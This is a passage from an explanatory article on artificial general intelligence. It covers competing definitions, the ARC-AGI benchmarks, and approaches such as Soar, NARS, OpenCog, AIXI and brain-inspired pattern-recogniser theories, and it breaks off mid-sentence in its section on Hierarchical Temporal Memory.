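# Artificial general intelligence as a research goal: brain-inspired and pattern-recognition approaches and the debate over their prospects

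## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and what makes a system narrow?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could learn and do the broad range of intellectual work that people can, including work nobody prepared it for. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or sorting photographs. They disagree about what would count as AGI, and therefore about whether any existing system comes close.

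Most of the money and attention in artificial general intelligence (AGI) now goes to companies that train ever larger artificial neural networks on text and other data. Since the early 2000s, a smaller group of researchers has pursued AGI as a goal in itself by other means. Many of them start from a theory of the brain. Some think the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Others think that it consists of small columns that each model objects, that the brain works by predicting sensory input, or that inborn rewards steer its learning. A few researchers start from logic or mathematics instead. Whether any of these approaches can achieve AGI depends partly on how the term is defined.

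### Origin of the term

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build thinking machines. According to Pei Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), the ambitious early projects failed, and mainstream AI gradually moved to special-purpose solutions for particular domains in the 1970s and 1980s. Calls for general-purpose systems returned between about 2004 and 2007.

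Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term, heard of the article only years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", a title he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the makers of a chess computer like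 Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines really have minds. The new name also echoed the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel still finds "general" problematic, since no real system will ever be totally general.

In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that they were naming a body of work that had no name yet, and that it differed from ordinary AI research by explicitly aiming to engineer general intelligence in the short term. They had a stake in this work because they were the chief architects of the Novamente AI Engine, one of the projects the book describes, and ran the company behind it. The sources variously date the book to 2005, 2006 and 2007.

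Around 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006. Mainstream AI researchers did not share their outlook, so the group started its own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009. They did not share a definition of AGI or a method. Wang writes that many of them saw AGI as the original AI, renamed because "AI" had come to mean problem-specific work. In 2007, he and Goertzel clarified that they meant a machine with the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience", not one that solves every problem.

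### Networks, training and rewards

An artificial neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. In a network that classifies photographs, the bottom layer receives the pixels and the top layer produces one number per category. Deep learning means training networks with many layers.

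Training begins with random weights, so the network's first answers are useless. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the right answer and computes an error, *E*. It then calculates the derivative ∂*E*/∂*w* for each weight *w*, which measures how *E* would change if *w* rose a little. Backpropagation, the standard method, computes all these derivatives in one pass. It works backwards from the error through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate how much each weight contributed. The program then lowers the error by changing each weight slightly, from *w* to *w* − η ∂*E*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step. After millions of such steps, the network can classify new photographs, provided they are not too different from those in its training set.

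A large language model (LLM) is a deep network that developers first train to predict text. The right answer is the next word or word fragment in an existing document, so nobody has to label the data. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, usually in part through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A rule called the reward function assigns the reward, and nobody has to show the model the correct action.

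Some systems also have a world model, which is an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. The system can use these predictions to compare plans before it acts. A robot without a world model may have to push a few glasses to learn that they can fall over.

### Three definitions of the goal

Many people define AGI by comparison with human performance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version, in which an AI must match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of human test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage,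 long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing, and speed. The definition leaves out physical skills and gives each ability ten points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to any definition of intelligence that rests on skill alone. He argues that a developer can produce skill at any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person must use general intelligence to learn to play chess well, whereas a chess program shows only the intelligence of its programmers. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

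That difficulty has a formula. Let *T* be the shortest program that performs best on the training examples, and *S* the shortest program that performs well enough on the test. Then

generalisation difficulty = *H*(*S* | *T*) / *H*(*S*)

where *H*(*S*) is the length of *S*, and *H*(*S* | *T*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *T*. A value of zero means that the training solution already works on the test. Near one, it is almost no help. Nobody can compute *H* in general, so the formula serves as a guide for designing tests and cannot grade a system directly. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a commentary in dialogue form, likes the definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning.

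Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. The system has limited memory and computing power, must respond in time, and may meet a kind of problem it has never seen. Under this definition, a weak system that copes sensibly with its ignorance can be more intelligent than a strong one with a stored answer for everything. Wang lists a matching sense of "general", in which a system can *try* any problem it can represent, whether or not it succeeds. He also reports the usual complaints that the idea is vague and that such a system need not resemble a person in behaviour or ability.

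GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, fares differently under each. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 57 points out of 100, so it was not an AGI but was over halfway there. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories.

Even that verdict depends on how the ten scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI (2025)* considers how a severe deficit in one faculty can impair the whole, and compares the results of different methods. The usual method is a generalised mean, which raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57. With *p* = ½, the same profile yields about 49. As *p* approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so the single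 zero for memory makes the total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the concern. They write that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment (2026)*, a comparison of families of AGI definitions, credits this one with well-tested instruments and a precise reference group. It also finds a gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether an AGI must act without prompting or only needs to answer prompts well.

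Under Chollet's definition, GPT-5's 57 points are weak evidence of general intelligence, because it learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Its marks for knowledge may reflect the amount of training data rather than an ability to learn efficiently. Its score of zero on a small reasoning item is more informative, since that item requires the system to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses. Wang's criterion seems even harder for GPT-5 to meet. The weights of a model like GPT-5 stay fixed while people use it, so it can adapt within a conversation but does not retain what it learned for the next one unless that information is stored outside the model. The missing memory loses GPT-5 ten points on the human-parity scale, but it is central to Wang's criterion.

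OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a commercial definition, under which a system would count as AGI once it could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this definition, arguing that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

### Where "narrow" fits

An image classifier of the 2010s is narrow by every serious definition. A network built for the ImageNet competition, a contest in recognising objects in photographs, has one output for each category on a fixed list. It may label a dog correctly, but it cannot describe what the dog is doing or answer a question about it. To use the network for another task, engineers have to change its outputs and train it on new labelled examples. Even on its original task, a classifier may rely on a shortcut, such as surface texture, instead of what the picture shows.

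A language model of 2026 has no fixed list of tasks. The same network with the same weights can draft a letter, debug a program and work through a proof, and the user changes its task by describing another one. Such a model is not narrow if "narrow" refers to the number of things a system can do.

The dispute is over how the model acquired those abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models which reason step by step can automate a domain only if their training covered enough knowledge of it and the domain provides an exact way to check answers. It considers these models still tied to task-specific training, although they now train on chains of reasoning about the task rather than on the literal task data. It adds that human reasoning is not tied to domain knowledge in this way, but that contrast seems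 overstated, since an excellent physician may reason poorly about contract law. The Foundation also grants that these models have some ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Hendrycks and colleagues took a middle position in 2025, describing current systems as narrower than educated people overall but far better at some particular tasks.

### ARC-AGI as a test of learning

Chollet built a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and its three versions show how hard it is to separate skill from learning. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, each task shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, a diagonal line travels until it hits a red obstacle and then rebounds. The test-taker receives a new input grid and must construct the output, including its height and width, with every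 cell correct. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours.

Every task has its own rule, so memorising old solutions should not help. The tasks also avoid language and facts about the world. They assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, which developmental psychologists believe is inborn or nearly so. It covers the persistence of objects, the goals of agents, small numbers, and simple geometry.

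This did not prevent brute-force solutions. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in the first competition solved only a fifth of the hidden tasks, but that all the entries combined solved nearly half, mostly by searching through huge numbers of candidate programs. The organisers had also reused the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions, and each published score leaked a little information about them.

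ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format of ARC-AGI-1 but makes the rules harder to find by search. A task may combine several interacting rules, require steps that each depend on the previous result, change how a rule applies depending on context, or define a symbol's meaning within the grid. More than 400 members of the public tried candidate tasks, and the designers kept only those that at least two people could solve. The Foundation puts the average human solving time at about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues had given 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2, which is still several times the ARC-AGI-1 figure.

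Another weakness of a static puzzle format is that a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation believes that this happened, intentionally or not. While testing Google's Gemini 3, it noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

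ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most five action keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what probably counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The early levels are easy and teach the basics, which later levels combine. Most of the games are secret and deliberately different from the public samples.

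The score depends on how efficiently the machine acts. If a strong but not exceptional human finishes a level in *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped slightly above the human standard. A machine that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 scores one per cent. This is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of right answers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI (2026)*, a survey of work on the benchmarks, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game, so computing between moves does not affect the score, although the public leaderboard shows what each run cost.

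The official leaderboard also excludes software tailored to the games. In early trials, one such add-on took a model from complete failure to near-perfect play in one game but made no difference in another. The Foundation describes its target as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, which combines Chollet's measure with a comparison to humans.

### What each approach takes from the brain

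Defining AGI does not determine how to build it. Wang sorts AGI projects by the level at which they try to reproduce human intelligence: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, problem-solving capability, mental functions, or general principles of rationality. The table below orders the approaches more simply, by how much each borrows from the brain. The boundaries are rough. For example, Wang groups active inference, a theory that the brain predicts its own sensations, with the structural approaches, while the table places it under learning algorithms. Language models are in the last row because the units of a neural network imitate nerve cells only loosely, and scaling adds parameters, data and computation without borrowing anything more from biology.

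| Taken from the brain | Approach | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The whole wiring | Simulate one particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour | Whole brain emulation |
| The circuit | Copy the arrangement of cells in the cortex | Hierarchies of pattern recognisers; models of cortical columns |
| The learning algorithm | Copy how the brain learns and decides, without copying a particular brain | Active inference; Steven Byrnes's "brain-like AGI", which learns from inborn rewards |
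| The mental functions | Build modules for memory, reasoning and action, and connect them | Soar and ACT-R, two long-running cognitive architectures |
| Nothing, or very little | Start from mathematics or logic, or enlarge networks trained on data | AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run; NARS, Wang's reasoning system; large language models |

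## How do the approaches built on logic, cognitive architecture and mathematics work?

Soar, NARS, OpenCog and AIXI do not draw on the brain's circuits, so they are a baseline for judging the approaches that do. Wang groups them by how they are built. The designers of Soar and OpenCog drew up an architecture, then filled it with modules, which are hard to coordinate. NARS and AIXI each use a single technique to account for everything, and it is hard to extend that technique far enough.

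### Soar

A cognitive architecture is the fixed machinery that stores, applies and extends an agent's knowledge, whatever the task. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on one such architecture, Soar, in the early 1980s. According to Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Soar's main hypothesis is that there are enough regularities above the level of nerve cells to capture how the mind functions. Soar therefore works mostly with symbols and if-then rules.

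The unit of behaviour is the operator, a single step that may be external, such as driving a robot forward, or internal, such as adding two numbers. Soar chooses and carries out operators in a repeating decision cycle. The water-jug puzzle, which *NL2GenSym* (2025) also uses, illustrates this cycle. Suppose an agent has a tap, a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug, and must measure out exactly one litre.

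1. Rules that match the current situation propose operators. Both jugs are empty, so the agent can only fill the large one or fill the small one.
2. Other rules evaluate the proposals, for example by marking one as better than another. This agent is new to the puzzle and has no such rules.
3. A fixed procedure tries to select an operator. It has two candidates and no grounds for choosing, so it reports an impasse.
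4. Soar opens a substate, a separate workspace for breaking the tie, and runs the same cycle there on imaginary jugs. The agent discovers that it can fill the small jug, pour the three litres into the large one, refill the small jug and top up the large one. The large jug has room for only two more litres, so one litre stays behind.
5. The substate returns a preference for filling the small jug. Soar selects that operator, deletes the substate and sends the command to the agent's motor system.

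Soar also learns from the impasse through a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the result and collects the facts about the original situation that those rules tested. In this puzzle, those facts are the goal, the sizes of the jugs and the fact that both were empty. They become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. The next time the agent meets the puzzle, the rule fires at once, without an impasse or slow deliberation. Chunking requires the decisions in the substate to be deterministic, so Soar does not use it where numerical estimates of reward settled the choice.

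Other gaps in knowledge lead to the same process. If a robot selects "fetch" but has no rule for carrying it out, it uses the substate to break the operator into smaller ones, such as finding the object and going to it. Soar therefore needs no separate modules for planning and dividing tasks. Later versions added reinforcement learning, a store of facts and a record of past experiences, although Soar still has no automatic way to learn new facts for that store.

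Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991), in *A primary analysis of the Soar architecture*, assessed Soar as a basis for general intelligence, using multi-column subtraction as an example. The Soar team's tutorial slides, *Soar Basics* (2016), list more than 100 systems built with it, including agents for robots, computer games and large simulations. This shows that the architecture is versatile, but one agent that could do all these jobs would be stronger evidence of generality than a hundred agents with separate bodies of knowledge.

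The main objection is that people have to write much of that knowledge. In *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), Goertzel recalls that the rule-based AI of his youth seemed tedious, and that encoding by hand everything a human-like mind needs seemed absurd. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is a broader version of this objection, holding that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat built-in human knowledge. Soar's defenders can point to chunking, but it mainly compiles what an agent can already work out from its existing knowledge.

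Language models are a newer source of knowledge for Soar. In *CogRec* (2025), a Soar agent that recommends products sends a description of each impasse to a language model, and chunking turns the advice into a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. This reduces the programmers' work, but chunking guarantees only that a rule follows from the reasoning in the substate, so the agent may learn a permanent mistake if the language model's advice is wrong. Such hybrids also get their broad knowledge from the kind of system to which Soar was supposed to be an alternative.

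### NARS

Soar interrupts its normal reasoning when knowledge is missing, whereas Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) treats missing knowledge as normal, in line with his definition of intelligence. NARS has no axioms about the world, that is, no statements that it accepts and never revises. Every belief has two numbers that summarise the evidence so far, and new evidence can change both.

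Take the belief that swans are white. If the system has seen *w* swans and *w*⁺ of them were white, then

frequency *f* = *w*⁺ / *w*

confidence *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

The designer chooses the constant *k*, a positive number. Confidence is the evidence the system has now as a share of what it would have after *k* more observations. If the system has seen four swans and three were white, then with *k* = 1, *f* = 3/4 = 0.75 and *c* = 4/5 = 0.8. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013) describes a version of NARS with *k* = 2, which would give a confidence of 0.67.

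Suppose a report arrives from another lake, where one of five swans was white. On its own, this gives *f* = 0.2 and *c* = 5/6, or about 0.83. If the two sets of observations don't overlap, NARS adds them together. Four of the nine swans were white, so *f* is now 4/9, about 0.44, and *c* is 9/10. NARS doesn't need to store the original counts, because it can recover them from the confidence with *w* = *kc* / (1 − *c*). Confidence rose even though the proportion of white swans differed between the lakes, because confidence measures only the amount of evidence.

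Confidence also determines how easily a belief changes. One more black swan would lower the frequency from 0.75 to 0.6 if the system had seen only four swans, but would barely change it after 4,000. A single probability of 0.75 would not show this difference. This is a good reason to keep a second number, but not a decisive argument for NARS, because a statistician can express the same difference with a probability distribution over the unknown frequency.

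The system needs to combine the two numbers in order to act. *DriftScript* (2026), which presents a programming language for NARS agents, describes an "expectation" value for this. The usual formula is *c*(*f* − ½) + ½, which moves frequencies based on little evidence closer to one half. The first four swans give an expectation of 0.7, and all nine give 0.45.

NARS can also draw conclusions that go beyond its premises. From "swans are white" and "swans are birds", it can tentatively conclude that birds are white. The conclusion has the same frequency as the first premise, but since swans count as at most one piece of evidence about birds, its confidence cannot exceed ½ when *k* = 1. Further levels of the logic handle sets, implications, time, and goal-directed actions, and the ninth and last level covers self-monitoring. NARS spends its limited time on whatever has the highest priority.

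*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) criticises the practice of copying a frequency from a premise, which differs drastically from anything in Bayesian statistics. But the paper also finds that NARS and Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), OpenCog's own logic of uncertainty, often produce similar values for frequency times confidence when the underlying probabilities are very uncertain. NARS may therefore be a reasonable approximation when evidence is scarce, which is the situation Wang designed it for.

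The more serious objection is that NARS has few results at scale. One recent benchmark, *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026), translates English reasoning problems into Narsese, the formal language of NARS, and runs them on an implementation named ONA. It keeps only the problems that ONA answers correctly. Every program in the benchmark therefore works, which makes it useful for testing translation. But a high score would be weak evidence of how often NARS reasons correctly on problems that were not filtered this way.

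Wang argues that no particular set of problems defines intelligence and that special-purpose solutions lack flexibility. He develops NARS in stages, extending the logic and then adjusting memory and control to match. His argument gives some reason not to judge NARS by whether it can beat a chess program at chess, but less reason to excuse it from tests of learning. A system designed for unfamiliar situations should do well on tests such as ARC-AGI, where the tasks are new and the examples few.

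### OpenCog and Hyperon

Goertzel, by contrast, expects that no single logic or learning method will be enough. He has long thought of a mind as a collection of patterns that recognise patterns in themselves and in the world, form habits, and combine with one another. In the 1990s he tried to build such systems directly, with no practical success. His next project was Webmind, a design for many software agents spread over the internet, followed by Novamente, which was more structured. OpenCog came after that, and Hyperon is a version of OpenCog rewritten largely from scratch to make it faster and easier to use.

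The Atomspace, a shared graph of knowledge, is at the centre of the system. Its elements, called atoms, can represent objects, concepts, relations, rules or pieces of program, and a link can connect other links as well as single items. One atom might represent a cup, another the relation "on the table", and a third the belief that cups usually contain drinks, along with a measure of its reliability. Each part of the system can access anything the others write into the graph.

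Programmers work with the graph in MeTTa, a language Goertzel's team created for Hyperon. A MeTTa program can contain a pattern with blanks, such as "*x* is a parent of Bob", and the interpreter searches the graph for atoms that fill them. Other expressions are rules for rewriting one pattern as another. MeTTa programs are themselves made of atoms, so a program can inspect or change itself and other programs. The team hopes this will eventually let the system improve its own code.

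Goertzel expects the methods to do better together than separately, a benefit he calls cognitive synergy. For example, if a virtual robot has to find out how to open a box, PLN may face too many possible chains of inference to explore. An evolutionary method, which varies and recombines small programs, might discover that successful attempts all began with pressing the lid. Once this regularity is in the Atomspace, PLN can use it to narrow its search, and PLN's conclusions can suggest which programs to try next. Another mechanism directs processing time to the atoms that have recently been useful. Researchers could test for synergy by cutting off one method's access to the shared Atomspace and measuring how the others perform.

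The demonstrations the project describes are modest compared with its aims. Wang's overview, updated in February 2026, quotes the OpenCog team on controlling simple agents in virtual worlds and experimenting with the Nao, a small humanoid robot. These demonstrations belong to the older OpenCog. Hyperon has public code, but in 2023 Goertzel and colleagues described it as a system in progress with a tentative roadmap, and listed its early demonstrations as potential. Human-level intelligence, deliberate self-modification and operation across a decentralised network are announced goals. The decentralisation is partly political, since Goertzel wants to keep early AGI from being controlled by central bodies with narrow goals.

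Goertzel blames Webmind's failure on the infrastructure of the time, and even in the early 1990s he wondered whether his systems lacked scale or had a fundamental flaw. Goertzel and colleagues also argue that human-level intelligence has too many interdependent dimensions for simple architectures, a category in which they include language models. Lack of scale was a plausible explanation, since neural networks also looked unimpressive until they had enough data and computing power, but neural networks had measurable successes at each size. Hyperon has no similar record, so it is hard to tell whether its design needs more computing power or does not work.

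### AIXI and the measure behind it

Marcus Hutter's AIXI starts from the opposite assumption to NARS. It leaves out the limits on memory and time and asks what the best possible agent would do without them. Hutter and Shane Legg also devised a matching measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn each part of the phrase into mathematics:

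Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of the agent π. An agent here is any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds one. An environment μ ("mu") takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, possibly at random.
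- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight 2^(−*K*(μ)).

The weights encode Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

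Under the measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores below a simple program that just records which actions have paid off, because Deep Blue can exploit only one environment. AIXI gets the maximum score. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its rule for choosing an action at time *t*. It is easier to read in two parts:

ξ = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), summed over every program *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₊ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₜ₊ₘ*r*ₜ₊ₘ

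best *a*ₜ = arg max(*a*ₜ) Σ(*o*ₜ*r*ₜ) … max(*a*ₜ₊ₘ) Σ(*o*ₜ₊ₘ*r*ₜ₊ₘ) [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ] × ξ

The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and their subscripts give the time step. The agent looks ahead *m* further steps. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and *q* is a program, ℓ(*q*) bits long, that might be producing the agent's experiences. The weight ξ ("xi") measures how plausible a particular past and future are, given the actions. A program contributes only if it reproduces everything the agent has experienced so far, so the agent learns by eliminating programs.

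In the second line, the brackets after "max" and Σ show what each ranges over. Each Σ adds up the environment's possible responses, and each "max" picks the action that does best from that point on. "Arg max" gives the action with the highest total, rather than the total itself. Suppose only two programs still fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight. If it predicts a reward of 1 for going left, and the longer one predicts a reward of 1 for going right, AIXI goes left. It would go right only if the longer program predicted a reward more than eight times as large.

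No computer can follow this rule exactly. To find every program that fits the past, it would have to run all of them, and some never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. A computer can approach the right weights, but cannot in general determine how close it is. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure has the same problem, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Even if the computer had the right weights, the search through possible futures would soon become unmanageable. Veness and colleagues' encoding of noughts and crosses allows nine actions and 19,683 observations, so a naive search two moves deep would cover about 31 billion combinations.

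Their approximation replaces both parts. It averages over simple prediction trees that look at a limited number of recent bits, rather than considering all programs. It also samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones, since it doesn't examine them all. Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without giving it the rules, though they adjusted settings such as the planning depth for each. It came close to optimal play on eight of them, including a four-cell maze, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a poker game with three cards. The poker game took five million rounds of interaction with the environment.

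The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. A later version, described in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022), makes it easier for designers to supply background knowledge. This may help with larger problems, but it brings AIXI closer to relying on hand-built knowledge, which critics fault in Soar.

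The claim that AIXI is optimal, even in theory, also turned out weaker than it had seemed. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine *U*, much as the length of a text depends on the language. For pure prediction the choice matters little, because changing machines adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

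Their main example is a machine on which a "hell" environment has a very short program. Hell behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. An agent that obeys never sees evidence against hell, so it never comes to think hell less likely. In their construction, hell keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is a small number they can choose. With ε = 0.1, that weight is about 91 per cent. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, disobeying can then be worth at most about 0.09, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.1 from obedience.

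An AIXI built on one machine can therefore score close to the minimum on a Legg-Hutter measure built on another, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen measure. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any policy there is some environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals.

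One response is that such machines are contrived and a natural choice would avoid the problem, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Requiring that *U* can imitate an ordinary machine with a short translation program is not enough, since for ε = 0.01 the "hell" machine needs only a seven-bit translator. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that explores more can escape a bad starting assumption, but the known remedy makes it try actions it already expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

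Defenders of AIXI present it as a guide to designing agents, not a blueprint. Veness and colleagues compare it to the minimax principle, which defines perfect play in a two-player game and guides the design of programs that cannot compute it. Their own agent supports the comparison, since they derived it from the theory and it learned several different games. Unlike minimax, however, AIXI depends on a choice of machine that the theory does not specify. Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to that choice.

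## Is intelligence a hierarchy of pattern recognisers?

AIXI derives intelligence from a single formula. Several brain theorists have also looked for a single principle, but in anatomy. They believe that the cortex repeats one pattern-learning operation throughout, and that a machine with enough copies of the same basic circuit could therefore see, speak and plan.

### One operation for the whole cortex

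In 1978, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle suggested that most regions of the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, probably do much the same computation because they have much the same structure. The neocortex has similar layers almost everywhere, and its cells form narrow vertical columns. On this view, a patch of cortex handles vision because its input comes from the eyes, and would have handled hearing if its input had come from the ears. If this is right, AI engineers have only one algorithm to discover.

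Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot handheld computer, proposed an algorithm in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee. His memory-prediction theory holds that the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. If someone moved your front door handle a few centimetres, you would notice as soon as you reached for it, which suggests that your brain had predicted its position. In Hawkins's hierarchy, higher regions send predictions down, and lower regions send up whatever they failed to predict. He later revised the theory so that each cortical column models whole objects.

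Ray Kurzweil, who also forecasts human-level AI by the end of the 2020s, reached a similar view in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). He estimates that the neocortex contains about 300 million pattern recognisers, all of the same general kind, arranged in a hierarchy. In his account, when someone reads the word APPLE, stroke recognisers at the bottom respond to the diagonal and horizontal lines of the A. They send signals to a recogniser for the letter A, which responds to two diagonals and a crossbar. The letter recognisers then send signals to a recogniser for the whole word.

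Signals also run downwards. After A, P, P and L, the word recogniser signals the recogniser for E, which then needs less evidence to respond. If a coffee stain covers most of the E, one visible stroke may be enough. The recogniser for E can prime the recognisers for its strokes in the same way. This would explain why people can read smudged words, and perhaps why they overlook misprints.

Kurzweil applies the scheme to nearly all thought, including memory. He notes that people can easily recite the alphabet but struggle to recite it backwards, which suggests that they store it as an ordered sequence. For a machine version, he would use hierarchical hidden Markov models. These are statistical models that infer a hidden sequence, such as a speaker's intended words, from noisy evidence, such as a recording. He had already used hidden Markov models in commercial speech recognition. Like a newborn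 baby, the machine could do very little at first and would organise itself through repeated exposure to patterns.

### Hierarchical Temporal Memory

Kurzweil's book offered a plan, whereas Hawkins's company, Numenta, wrote programs. Its main algorithm was Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), which represents everything as a sparse pattern, in which only a few cells out of many are active. In a typical network, 40 out of 2,048 are active at a time. If *n* is the number of cells and *w* the number of active ones, then

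number of possible patterns = C(*n*, *w*) = *n*! / (*w*! (*n* − *w*)!)

There are about 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ ways to choose which 40 of 2,048 bits are active. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, compare this with the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Because there are so many patterns, HTM can afford to be tolerant. It treats two patterns as a match if they share at least θ active cells, so a damaged pattern can still match the original. The danger is that an unrelated pattern may match by accident. For a random pattern, the probability is

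*P*(false match) = Σ C(*w*, *b*) × C(*n* − *w*, *w* − *b*) / C(*n*, *w*), summed over *b* from θ to *w*

Here *b* is the number of cells that the two patterns share. The first factor counts the ways to choose the shared cells, and the second counts the ways to choose the rest. With four active cells out of 40, there are 91,390 patterns. If three shared cells are enough for a match, 144 patterns match on exactly three and one matches on all four, so the chance of a false match is 145 in 91,390, or about one in 630. With 40 active cells out of 2,048, HTM can accept a match on only 20 cells, and the chance of a false match is still about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶.

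That tiny figure applies only to random patterns. Real inputs are often related, and HTM is designed to give similar numbers overlapping patterns. The formula therefore shows that HTM will rarely confuse unrelated things, but not that it will distinguish similar ones.

HTM learns sequences with a layer of 2,048 small columns, each containing 32 cells. All the cells in a column respond to the same input, but each can represent that input in a different context. At each time step, the program does the following:

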